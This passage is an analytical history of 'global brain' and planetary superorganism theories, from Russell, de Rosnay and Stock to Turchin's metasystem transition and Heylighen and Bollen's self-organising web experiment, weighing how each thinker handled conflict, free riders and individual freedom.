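Even if the number were correct, it would need an explanation. Heylighen makes this objection too, calling the argument a "coarse analogy" and asking how and why a new level would emerge. Two earlier cases are too few to establish a law, and they don't explain why 10 billion units would be enough when 10 million would not. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex, yet Mayer-Kress and Barczys locate the higher functions in the cortex. Russell's own examples of superorganisms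 also have far fewer than 10 billion members. He mentions beehives, ants' nests and flocks of birds, and the largest flock he cites had 150 million shearwaters.

The best defence of both versions is that neither relied on numbers alone. Russell asked for organisation and connectivity, and Mayer-Kress and Barczys wanted enough links per unit, links of "the right kind" and enough activity. These conditions are more plausible than a head count, but nobody can check them in advance without knowing which kind of link is right. Mayer-Kress and Barczys suggested that bursts of synchronised activity on the network might be a sign of a global brain, like the brief coherent rhythms in a brain that perceives something. They admitted that it was unclear what "synchronous activity" would mean on a network. Their best example, and a good one of people solving a problem through a network, was the breaking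 of a cipher called RSA-129, a number problem that people had thought unsolvable. Students at MIT and some 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries solved it over the Internet in eight months.

### De Rosnay's cybiont

De Rosnay relied more on flows than on numbers. In *The Macroscope* (1979, first published in French in 1975), he followed matter, energy and information through the global organism. He published *Le Cerveau planétaire* ("The Planetary Brain") in 1986, and in the 1990s he combined the organism and its brain in a book published in English as *The Symbiotic Man* (2000). There he describes the cybiont, a planetary organism that includes people and their machines, other living things and whole nations.

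Symbiosis, in de Rosnay's sense, is a close and lasting partnership that benefits both sides. He applies the idea to people and their machines, and to humanity and its ecosystem. A parasite lives just as closely with its host but takes without giving back, and may kill it. In the hopeful version that Heylighen relates, the partnership between humanity and the Earth goes further, and humanity becomes an organ that helps the whole make decisions. Russell had used a harsher image when he warned that humanity could become a "planetary cancer". De Rosnay's image of a parasite allows more room for compromise, because parasite and host can both survive if the parasite changes its behaviour.

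According to *Homo symbioticus*, a review from the Munich policy research centre C·A·P, de Rosnay regards the planetary organism as ill. Global warming is its fever, pollution and rubbish dumps are diseases of its digestion, and the hole in the ozone layer is its skin cancer. The cause is economic. People use up non-renewable resources without paying the full price and dump their waste for free, so actions that are rational for each of them add up to a result nobody wants.

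Comparing warming to a fever helps readers see it as a symptom of a disorder elsewhere in the system, but misleads them about what happens next. In a real fever, the body raises its own temperature to fight an infection and lowers it afterwards. The Earth has no target temperature, and warming does not fight the pollution that causes it. De Rosnay's economic explanation doesn't need the medical comparison, and it suggests charging for the damage as a remedy.

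The symbiosis between people and machines is harder to assess. A machine has no obvious welfare, so it is unclear how it benefits. De Rosnay's argument may not depend on the machine benefiting, because he saw the main difficulty as human: "The great challenge of the future will not be technical". getAbstract's *The Symbiotic Man* calls the book "a gold mine of provocative ideas" but warns that it is not a light read, since it combines chemistry, computing, chaos theory and much else.

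### Stock's Metaman

The biologist Gregory Stock thought the superorganism already existed and was doing well. In *Metaman* (1993), he used the name Metaman for humanity together with its technology. He described individual people as its cells, libraries as its memory and the mass media as its consciousness. He expected people to merge with machines, as in his subtitle, *The Merging of Humans and Machines into a Global Superorganism*, whereas the partners in de Rosnay's symbiosis stay distinct, at least in principle. Stock also thought Metaman might soon reproduce by spreading into space.

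Like Spencer, Stock compared the growth of railways and communication networks with the growth of arteries and nerves. The artery is a good analogy for why large societies need transport, because a city, like a cell deep inside a large animal, depends on supplies brought to it. But cells don't have to buy the oxygen that arteries deliver. A railway company builds where it expects customers, and a government may build where it wants to move troops. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, ships carried food out of the country while people who couldn't afford it starved.

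That case matters because Stock expected Metaman to overcome natural disasters, including famines. The reading list on the Principia Cybernetica Web describes his book as an optimistic picture with "many statistics on economic, social and technological progress". Such figures can measure growth in trade or communication, but that growth does not show that a single organism is growing, since rival countries can trade more with each other and remain rivals.

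Two reviewers made similar complaints. Kenneth Haygood wrote that Stock's data supported particular points but distracted readers from a "more penetrating examination of the concept", and that Stock did not look at forces that might work against it. Patric Hedlund gave the wars in Yugoslavia as a counterexample and doubted that Metaman's awareness would be enough to stop it from destroying itself. Stock remained optimistic. When Russell later asked in the discussion group they both belonged to whether the growing global brain would be sane or insane, Stock defended modern society and described human selfishness as biologically natural.

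### How fair are Heylighen's verdicts?

Heylighen's criticism that organicism ignores conflict and favours the status quo applies fairly well to Stock. Someone who treats all of humanity's technology as one healthy organism will struggle to say which parts are harming which people.

The verdict is unfair to de Rosnay, whose explanation of pollution starts from a conflict between individual and common interests. He also wanted to change the economy that encourages it. The verdict doesn't fit Spencer either. Heylighen writes that advocates of laissez-faire reject organicism because they abhor the idea of people as cells subordinate to a collective. But Spencer was an organicist who opposed state interference, and he used the comparison with the body to argue that society has no claims of its own.

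Heylighen finds wishful thinking in emergentism, because emergentists assume that a global brain will appear if people simply communicate more, become more conscious or use technology. Russell, however, called the present crisis a test that humanity might fail, and expected evolution to discard humanity if it did. Heylighen's criticism still applies to Russell's remedy, because Russell had no good account of how meditation would spread or why selfish people would cooperate once they were connected.

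Heylighen (2007) makes a broader criticism in *The Global Superorganism*, writing that Russell, de Rosnay and Stock remain "mostly on the level of metaphor", pointing out likenesses without analysing the mechanisms behind them. This is true of the artery and embryo comparisons, but less true of de Rosnay's account of unpriced resources, which describes a mechanism an economist could study without accepting the idea of a cybiont.

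### Who borrowed from whom?

Russell's debts to Miller and Teilhard are the clearest, and Mayer-Kress and Barczys in turn cite Russell for the threshold of 10 billion.

The evidence of influence is weaker for de Rosnay and Stock. In 2007 Heylighen named Miller and Teilhard among the sources that had inspired the whole group, but he did not say who took what from whom. De Rosnay published *The Macroscope* in French three years before Miller's *Living Systems* appeared, so he could have drawn on Miller's earlier papers but not on the book. Stock knew that the comparison was old, since Heylighen cites him for tracing it back to Aristotle. Heylighen also says that Stock argues "like Spencer", but this similarity does not show that Stock borrowed from Spencer.

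Spencer, Russell and Heylighen also all use slime moulds as an example, because their cells can live separately and then gather into a single moving mass. Slime moulds are an obvious choice for anyone comparing people with cells that can live alone, so the later writers may not have borrowed the example from the earlier ones.

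## What did Principia Cybernetica keep, and what did it change?

Valentin Turchin supplied most of the theory behind the Principia Cybernetica Project. He published it in *The Phenomenon of Science* in 1977, twelve years before the project began. The book's title paid tribute to Teilhard, and like Teilhard, Turchin thought evolution would eventually join people into a larger being. But he also proposed a mechanism by which evolution builds one level of organisation on top of another, and the project kept this mechanism at the centre of its philosophy.

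### The metasystem transition

Turchin's mechanism was the metasystem transition, in which systems that used to act separately come under a new control that coordinates them and selects among their possible actions.

The evolution of animals from single cells is an example. The first many-celled organisms were clumps of similar cells. As controls on cell growth and division developed, the cells could specialise, some as nerve cells and others as liver or blood cells. A nerve cell depends on other cells for food and oxygen, so specialisation made more control necessary, and more control allowed further specialisation.

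This doesn't happen automatically. In *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, Heylighen and Campbell (1995) cite the biologist Leo Buss's count of 23 groups of protists, which are mostly single-celled organisms. Seventeen of the groups have many-celled members, but only three (plants, fungi and animals) developed specialised cells in more than a handful of species.

Turchin expected humanity to go through the same kind of transition and become a "superbeing", whose members would communicate through direct connections between their nervous systems. In a 1981 passage that Heylighen and Campbell quote, he wrote that this would probably produce "qualitatively new forms of suprapersonal consciousness", and compared it to merging people's souls. Having lived under Soviet rule, he repeatedly insisted that the superbeing would need free and creative members.

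### What the project took from each family

In his history, Heylighen describes Turchin's theory as a synthesis of organicism and emergentism, to which the project added encyclopedism.

The organicist part is the easiest to recognise. In 2007 Heylighen matched the subsystems on James Grier Miller's list to parts of society, such as refineries for the digestive system and reporters for the sense organs. Miller had followed information from where it enters a system to where it leaves. Heylighen wanted a loop, in which a system acts, perceives the result and corrects itself, so he replaced Miller's output stages with an "effector" that carries out decisions.

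The project kept emergentism's expectation of a new level of thought above the individual, but rejected Teilhard's account of how evolution gets there. In *Foundations and Methodology for an Evolutionary World View*, Heylighen (2000) complains that Teilhard and other early process philosophers were vague and mystical and treated evolution as if some force were guiding it towards a goal. The project holds that evolution works by blind variation and natural selection, with no Omega Point.

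Evolution does have a preferred direction, though, towards greater complexity, adaptivity and intelligence. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen even extrapolates the acceleration of innovation to a "singularity" around 2040, which he interprets as the transition to the global brain. The date makes this forecast much easier to check than Teilhard's. But a theory in which evolution has a direction and will soon cross a major threshold is closer to Teilhard's than Heylighen's criticism suggests.

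The project's website was a kind of small encyclopedia, which by 2000 held some 2,000 linked documents on subjects from mathematical infinity to the market. Almost every page had a parent page above it, and links led from each concept to the page that explained it. The founders had named the project after *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead used mathematical methods to give mathematics a foundation. The founders hoped to use cybernetic tools to unify cybernetics in a similar way.

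Readers could attach public comments, but three editors were building a single world view, which is closer to Wells's plan than to Wikipedia. The mathematician Ben Goertzel, a sympathetic colleague, calls the site great and popular in *The Principia Cybernetica Project* (2000). But he says it had not revived cybernetic philosophy, and that its ideas were basically the ones it had started with.

### Why humanity is not yet a superorganism

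The project's first major change to the older theories was to take conflict seriously. Heylighen and Campbell rejected their ally Turchin's view that society is already a superorganism. They also rejected the control theorist William Powers's view that no control exists above the level of the individual. They thought that laws, markets and morals do restrain people, but only loosely.

Their argument starts from competition between similar things. Trees in a forest compete for light, so each has to grow as tall as its neighbours. They get no more light than before, and growing taller uses up food and makes them easier for the wind to knock down. The trees would do better if they all stayed short, but a tree that did so alone would end up in the shade.

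Cooperation has the same weakness. If everybody pays for public transport, everybody benefits, but a passenger who doesn't pay benefits most. If free riders do better than contributors, their behaviour spreads and cooperation eventually collapses. Bodies and ant colonies mostly avoid this because the cells of a body share the same genes, and worker ants are sterile, so a selfish worker cannot pass on her selfishness. People can have children of their own, so they compete genetically with those they cooperate with.

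The remedy relies on culture. Heylighen and Campbell set out most of it in 1995, drawing on a model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, and Heylighen gave a shorter version in 2011:

1. People learn from many others at once, and tend to adopt the beliefs and habits of the majority around them.
2. The members of each group therefore become more alike, while small differences between groups grow larger.
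3. Where most people follow a cooperative rule, a free rider is usually in a minority of one and comes under strong pressure to conform.
4. Groups whose rules best promote cooperation outcompete other groups, so those rules spread.
5. As communication reaches further, cooperation extends to larger and larger groups.

The first three steps would work just as well for a bad rule, since a majority can enforce a blood feud as easily as honesty. Only the fourth step favours good rules, and it needs at least two groups. If cooperation extended to the whole world, there would be no rival group, and nothing in this mechanism would stop the global group's rules from getting worse.

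Heylighen and Campbell saw this problem. They doubted that nations would inevitably unite under one government, because they could find no "obvious node of selection" at the global level. They also thought that outside threats strengthen solidarity within a group, and that this solidarity tends to come with hostility to outsiders, which makes it harder for groups to cooperate with one another. In 1995 they wrote that nobody could predict "how, when, or even whether" global integration would happen. The 2011 text still mentions fundamental obstacles, but it doesn't mention the lack of rivals, and it says that cooperation "will expand".

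Heylighen also cites the evolutionist John Stewart, who proposed that even a selfish ruler will come to suppress cheating. A warlord may seize a community to exploit it, then find that he must make it prosper to hold off other warlords. This mechanism also depends on rivals. A ruler of the whole world might still face challengers at home, but they could win by rewarding their own supporters instead of governing everyone well.

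### Can selection work without rival worlds?

Heylighen comes closest to replying in the 2007 paper, where he argues that once a society has a division of labour, "network selection" replaces selection between groups as the main driver of its evolution. Every firm or institution uses what others produce and produces something that others use. If a customer switches to a cheaper supplier for the same job, the old supplier has to improve or close. As the parts keep adapting to one another in this way, the network becomes more efficient "without need for external selection".

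Network selection answers part of the problem well, since a united world would still contain competing bakers and hospitals. But it explains efficiency better than honesty. A factory that secretly dumps its waste can undercut one that doesn't, and Heylighen accepts that markets neglect pollution unless a government steps in. He also says that division of labour can begin only with "a solid basis of cooperation". He suggests that markets in the former Soviet states failed to bring quick growth because people there could not rely on contracts or fair dealing. Network selection therefore seems to work only where free riders are already restrained, and it would have to explain that restraint.

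He adds that a failing government can be replaced, for instance when voters remove it. That would help a united world, though its voters would have no other country's system to compare with their own.

Heylighen also considers whether the world might split into rival superorganisms, and thinks this is unlikely. A country that cuts itself off loses trade and technology and falls behind. Even a whole bloc that cut itself off during the Cold War came under pressure to open up. Global communication also pushes people towards common standards, and he believes that the basic values of different cultures are much the same. If he is right, the world is less likely to divide, but it also loses the competition between groups that the 1995 remedy relied on.

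### A web that learns from its users

The second major change was to replace analogies with mechanisms that people could build. In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, Heylighen and Bollen (1996) proposed that the Web could learn by strengthening the links that people use often. The idea comes from Hebb's rule in neuroscience, under which connections strengthen between neurons that are active at nearly the same time.

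Heylighen worked on the details with his doctoral student Johan Bollen. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, give three rules. When a user goes from page A to page B, the link from A to B gains 1 point. The link back from B to A gains 0.3, on the assumption that if A is related to B, B is related to A. If the user continues to page C, a possible shortcut from A to C gains 0.5. Each page displays only its ten strongest links.

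Suppose that ten people go from a page about cats to one about mice, and from there to one about cheese. Leaving out whatever strength the links had at the start, the rules give these totals:

| Link | Points per user | After ten users |
|---|---|---|
| Cat to Mouse | 1 | 10 |
| Mouse to Cheese | 1 | 10 |
| Cat to Cheese | 0.5 | 5 |
| Mouse to Cat | 0.3 | 3 |
| Cheese to Mouse | 0.3 | 3 |

Five points may be enough to put a link to Cheese on the Cat page, even though nobody has yet gone straight from one to the other. Users can then choose the link, and each choice adds a full point. Bollen and Heylighen use this example because the shortcut is doubtful. They expected users to correct such mistakes by ignoring them. However, the rules never take points away, and the shortcut gains another half-point whenever somebody goes from Cat to Cheese through another page. It disappears from the Cat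 page only if ten other links overtake it.

They tested the rules on a network of 150 pages, one for each of the most frequent nouns in a large collection of English texts. The links began with small random strengths. Internet volunteers saw a word with ten others below it, chose the one they associated most strongly with the first word, and went to the chosen word's page. Principia Cybernetica Web records that the experiment ran twice in 1995, for a few weeks each time. More than 600 people took part in each run and made about ten choices on average. The first run used only the first two rules, and the second used all three.

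The network became organised quickly. At the start, "mind" was linked to words such as "table", "order" and "wife". After 600 choices across the whole network, "thought" and "idea" were at the top of its list, and they stayed there. By 2,500 choices, most words belonged to clusters of related words. In the second run, for example, "century", "evening" and "week" ended up together. The clusters from the two runs overlapped by 76 per cent, although the runs had different starting links and volunteers. At least six of the twenty strongest links in the second run had first gained strength through the shortcut and return rules, before users began choosing them directly.

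Popular words attracted more visitors, which further strengthened the links to them, and the network learned little about less popular words. The return rule reduced this effect. Bollen and Heylighen warned that two runs were too few to show that such a network would always settle into a similar structure.

The experiment is good evidence that simple rules can collect associations from many people without an editor. It is weaker evidence about the Web, because the volunteers were asked to choose related words, whereas someone browsing may follow a link out of boredom or by mistake. Bollen and Heylighen suggested giving points only when a reader stayed on a page for long enough. They also answered the objection that popularity would drive out unusual ideas, arguing that a link competes only with other links from the same page and that the readers of a specialised page probably know its subject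 well.

Learning associations is closer to memory than to thought. For thinking, Heylighen relied on "spreading activation", in which a program starts from several concepts and follows their strongest links to find what they have in common. In a prototype, "building", "work" and "paper" led to "office". He believed that the network could develop creative intelligence this way without sophisticated artificial intelligence programs, though the prototype's success was modest compared with that hope.

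The rules would also have needed changes to the way Web servers exchange information. Even the project's own site may not have used the rules. In 2000 Heylighen listed the site's innovations, including links that adapt to users, but that September Goertzel wrote that the experiments "have not yet been implemented" there. Perhaps Heylighen was counting the 1995 experiment as part of the site.

### Wikipedia without Wells's boards

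The learning web is also an example of stigmergy, which is coordination through the traces that people's work leaves behind. Heylighen distinguishes two forms. Quantitative stigmergy adds up many small traces, such as clicks on a link. In qualitative stigmergy, one person's work prompts another person to add something new, as on Wikipedia.

Wells's boards would have approved each text before the public read it. On Wikipedia, people generally publish first and correct one another afterwards, so no board has to know in advance what is missing or who could supply it.

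Heylighen thinks this also removes much of the free-rider problem. A person who reads an article without contributing leaves just as much for the next reader, unlike a herdsman whose animals eat the common grass. Contributors may gain a reputation or useful corrections. This reasoning fits readers who give nothing back better than it fits a company that rewrites the article about itself, because everyone then reads the worse version. Wikipedia deals with such people through written rules and administrators who can block them, much like the monitoring and legal control that Heylighen and Campbell had described in 1995. Stigmergy is therefore a better explanation of how the articles grow than of how they survive abuse.

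### Does integration threaten freedom?

Rayward extended his criticism of Wells to later theories of the global brain, arguing that they were deterministic and subordinated the individual to the whole. Heylighen does not answer him directly in his history, but refers readers to the 2007 paper for the view that a more "organic" society would increase freedom and diversity.

Heylighen argues there that a division of labour gives people more occupations to choose from, and that cheaper transport and communication let them move and speak more freely. Common rules can also increase freedom. For example, drivers give up the choice of which side of the road to use, but can then travel much further in safety.

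His best argument draws on the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who held that a controller needs at least as much variety as the system it controls. No central authority can match the variety of a whole society, so it has to leave most decisions to the people who carry them out. Heylighen gives the example of the Soviet economy, whose central planners could not work out how many shoes people needed. Even an ant colony finds food more efficiently if some ants leave the trail.

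This is a strong case against central planning, but it justifies freedom on the grounds that freedom makes the system work better, so it doesn't protect dissent that is merely a nuisance. The remedy for free riders makes this worse, because it depends on the majority imposing its beliefs on the minority. The pressure to conform falls on someone who refuses to join a persecution as well as on someone who refuses to pay a fare.

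Rayward's charge of determinism fits the 2007 paper rather well. Heylighen calls global integration "not only likely, but moreover desirable, and, in fact, inescapable", and thinks probably only a major catastrophe, such as nuclear war or an asteroid impact, could stop it.

### A historian among colleagues

Heylighen met Goertzel in 1996, and they founded the Global Brain Group, an email discussion list. Russell, de Rosnay, Stock, Turchin and Gottfried Mayer-Kress joined it. Members also discussed freedom. Goertzel describes an exchange from November 1999 in which Leor Gruendlinger wanted to keep his autonomy, "or at least lose it in stages". Steve Wishnevsky replied that churches, empires and bureaucracies had been larger and more permanent minds than ours for thousands of years. Goertzel thought a bureaucracy was much less intensely conscious than a person.

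After listing the group's members in his history, Heylighen writes that none of them "had tackled the problem of free riders", and then presents the solution he had worked out with Campbell. The criticism is fair to Russell and Stock but slightly unfair to de Rosnay, whose explanation of pollution describes a very similar problem.

In 2012 the Global Brain Institute opened at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, with Heylighen as director. The university's Leo Apostel centre also houses his research group on evolution, complexity and cognition. On its page about the evolution of complexity, the group says it continues the tradition of Principia Cybernetica, and it still calls the emergence of a new level a "metasystem transition".
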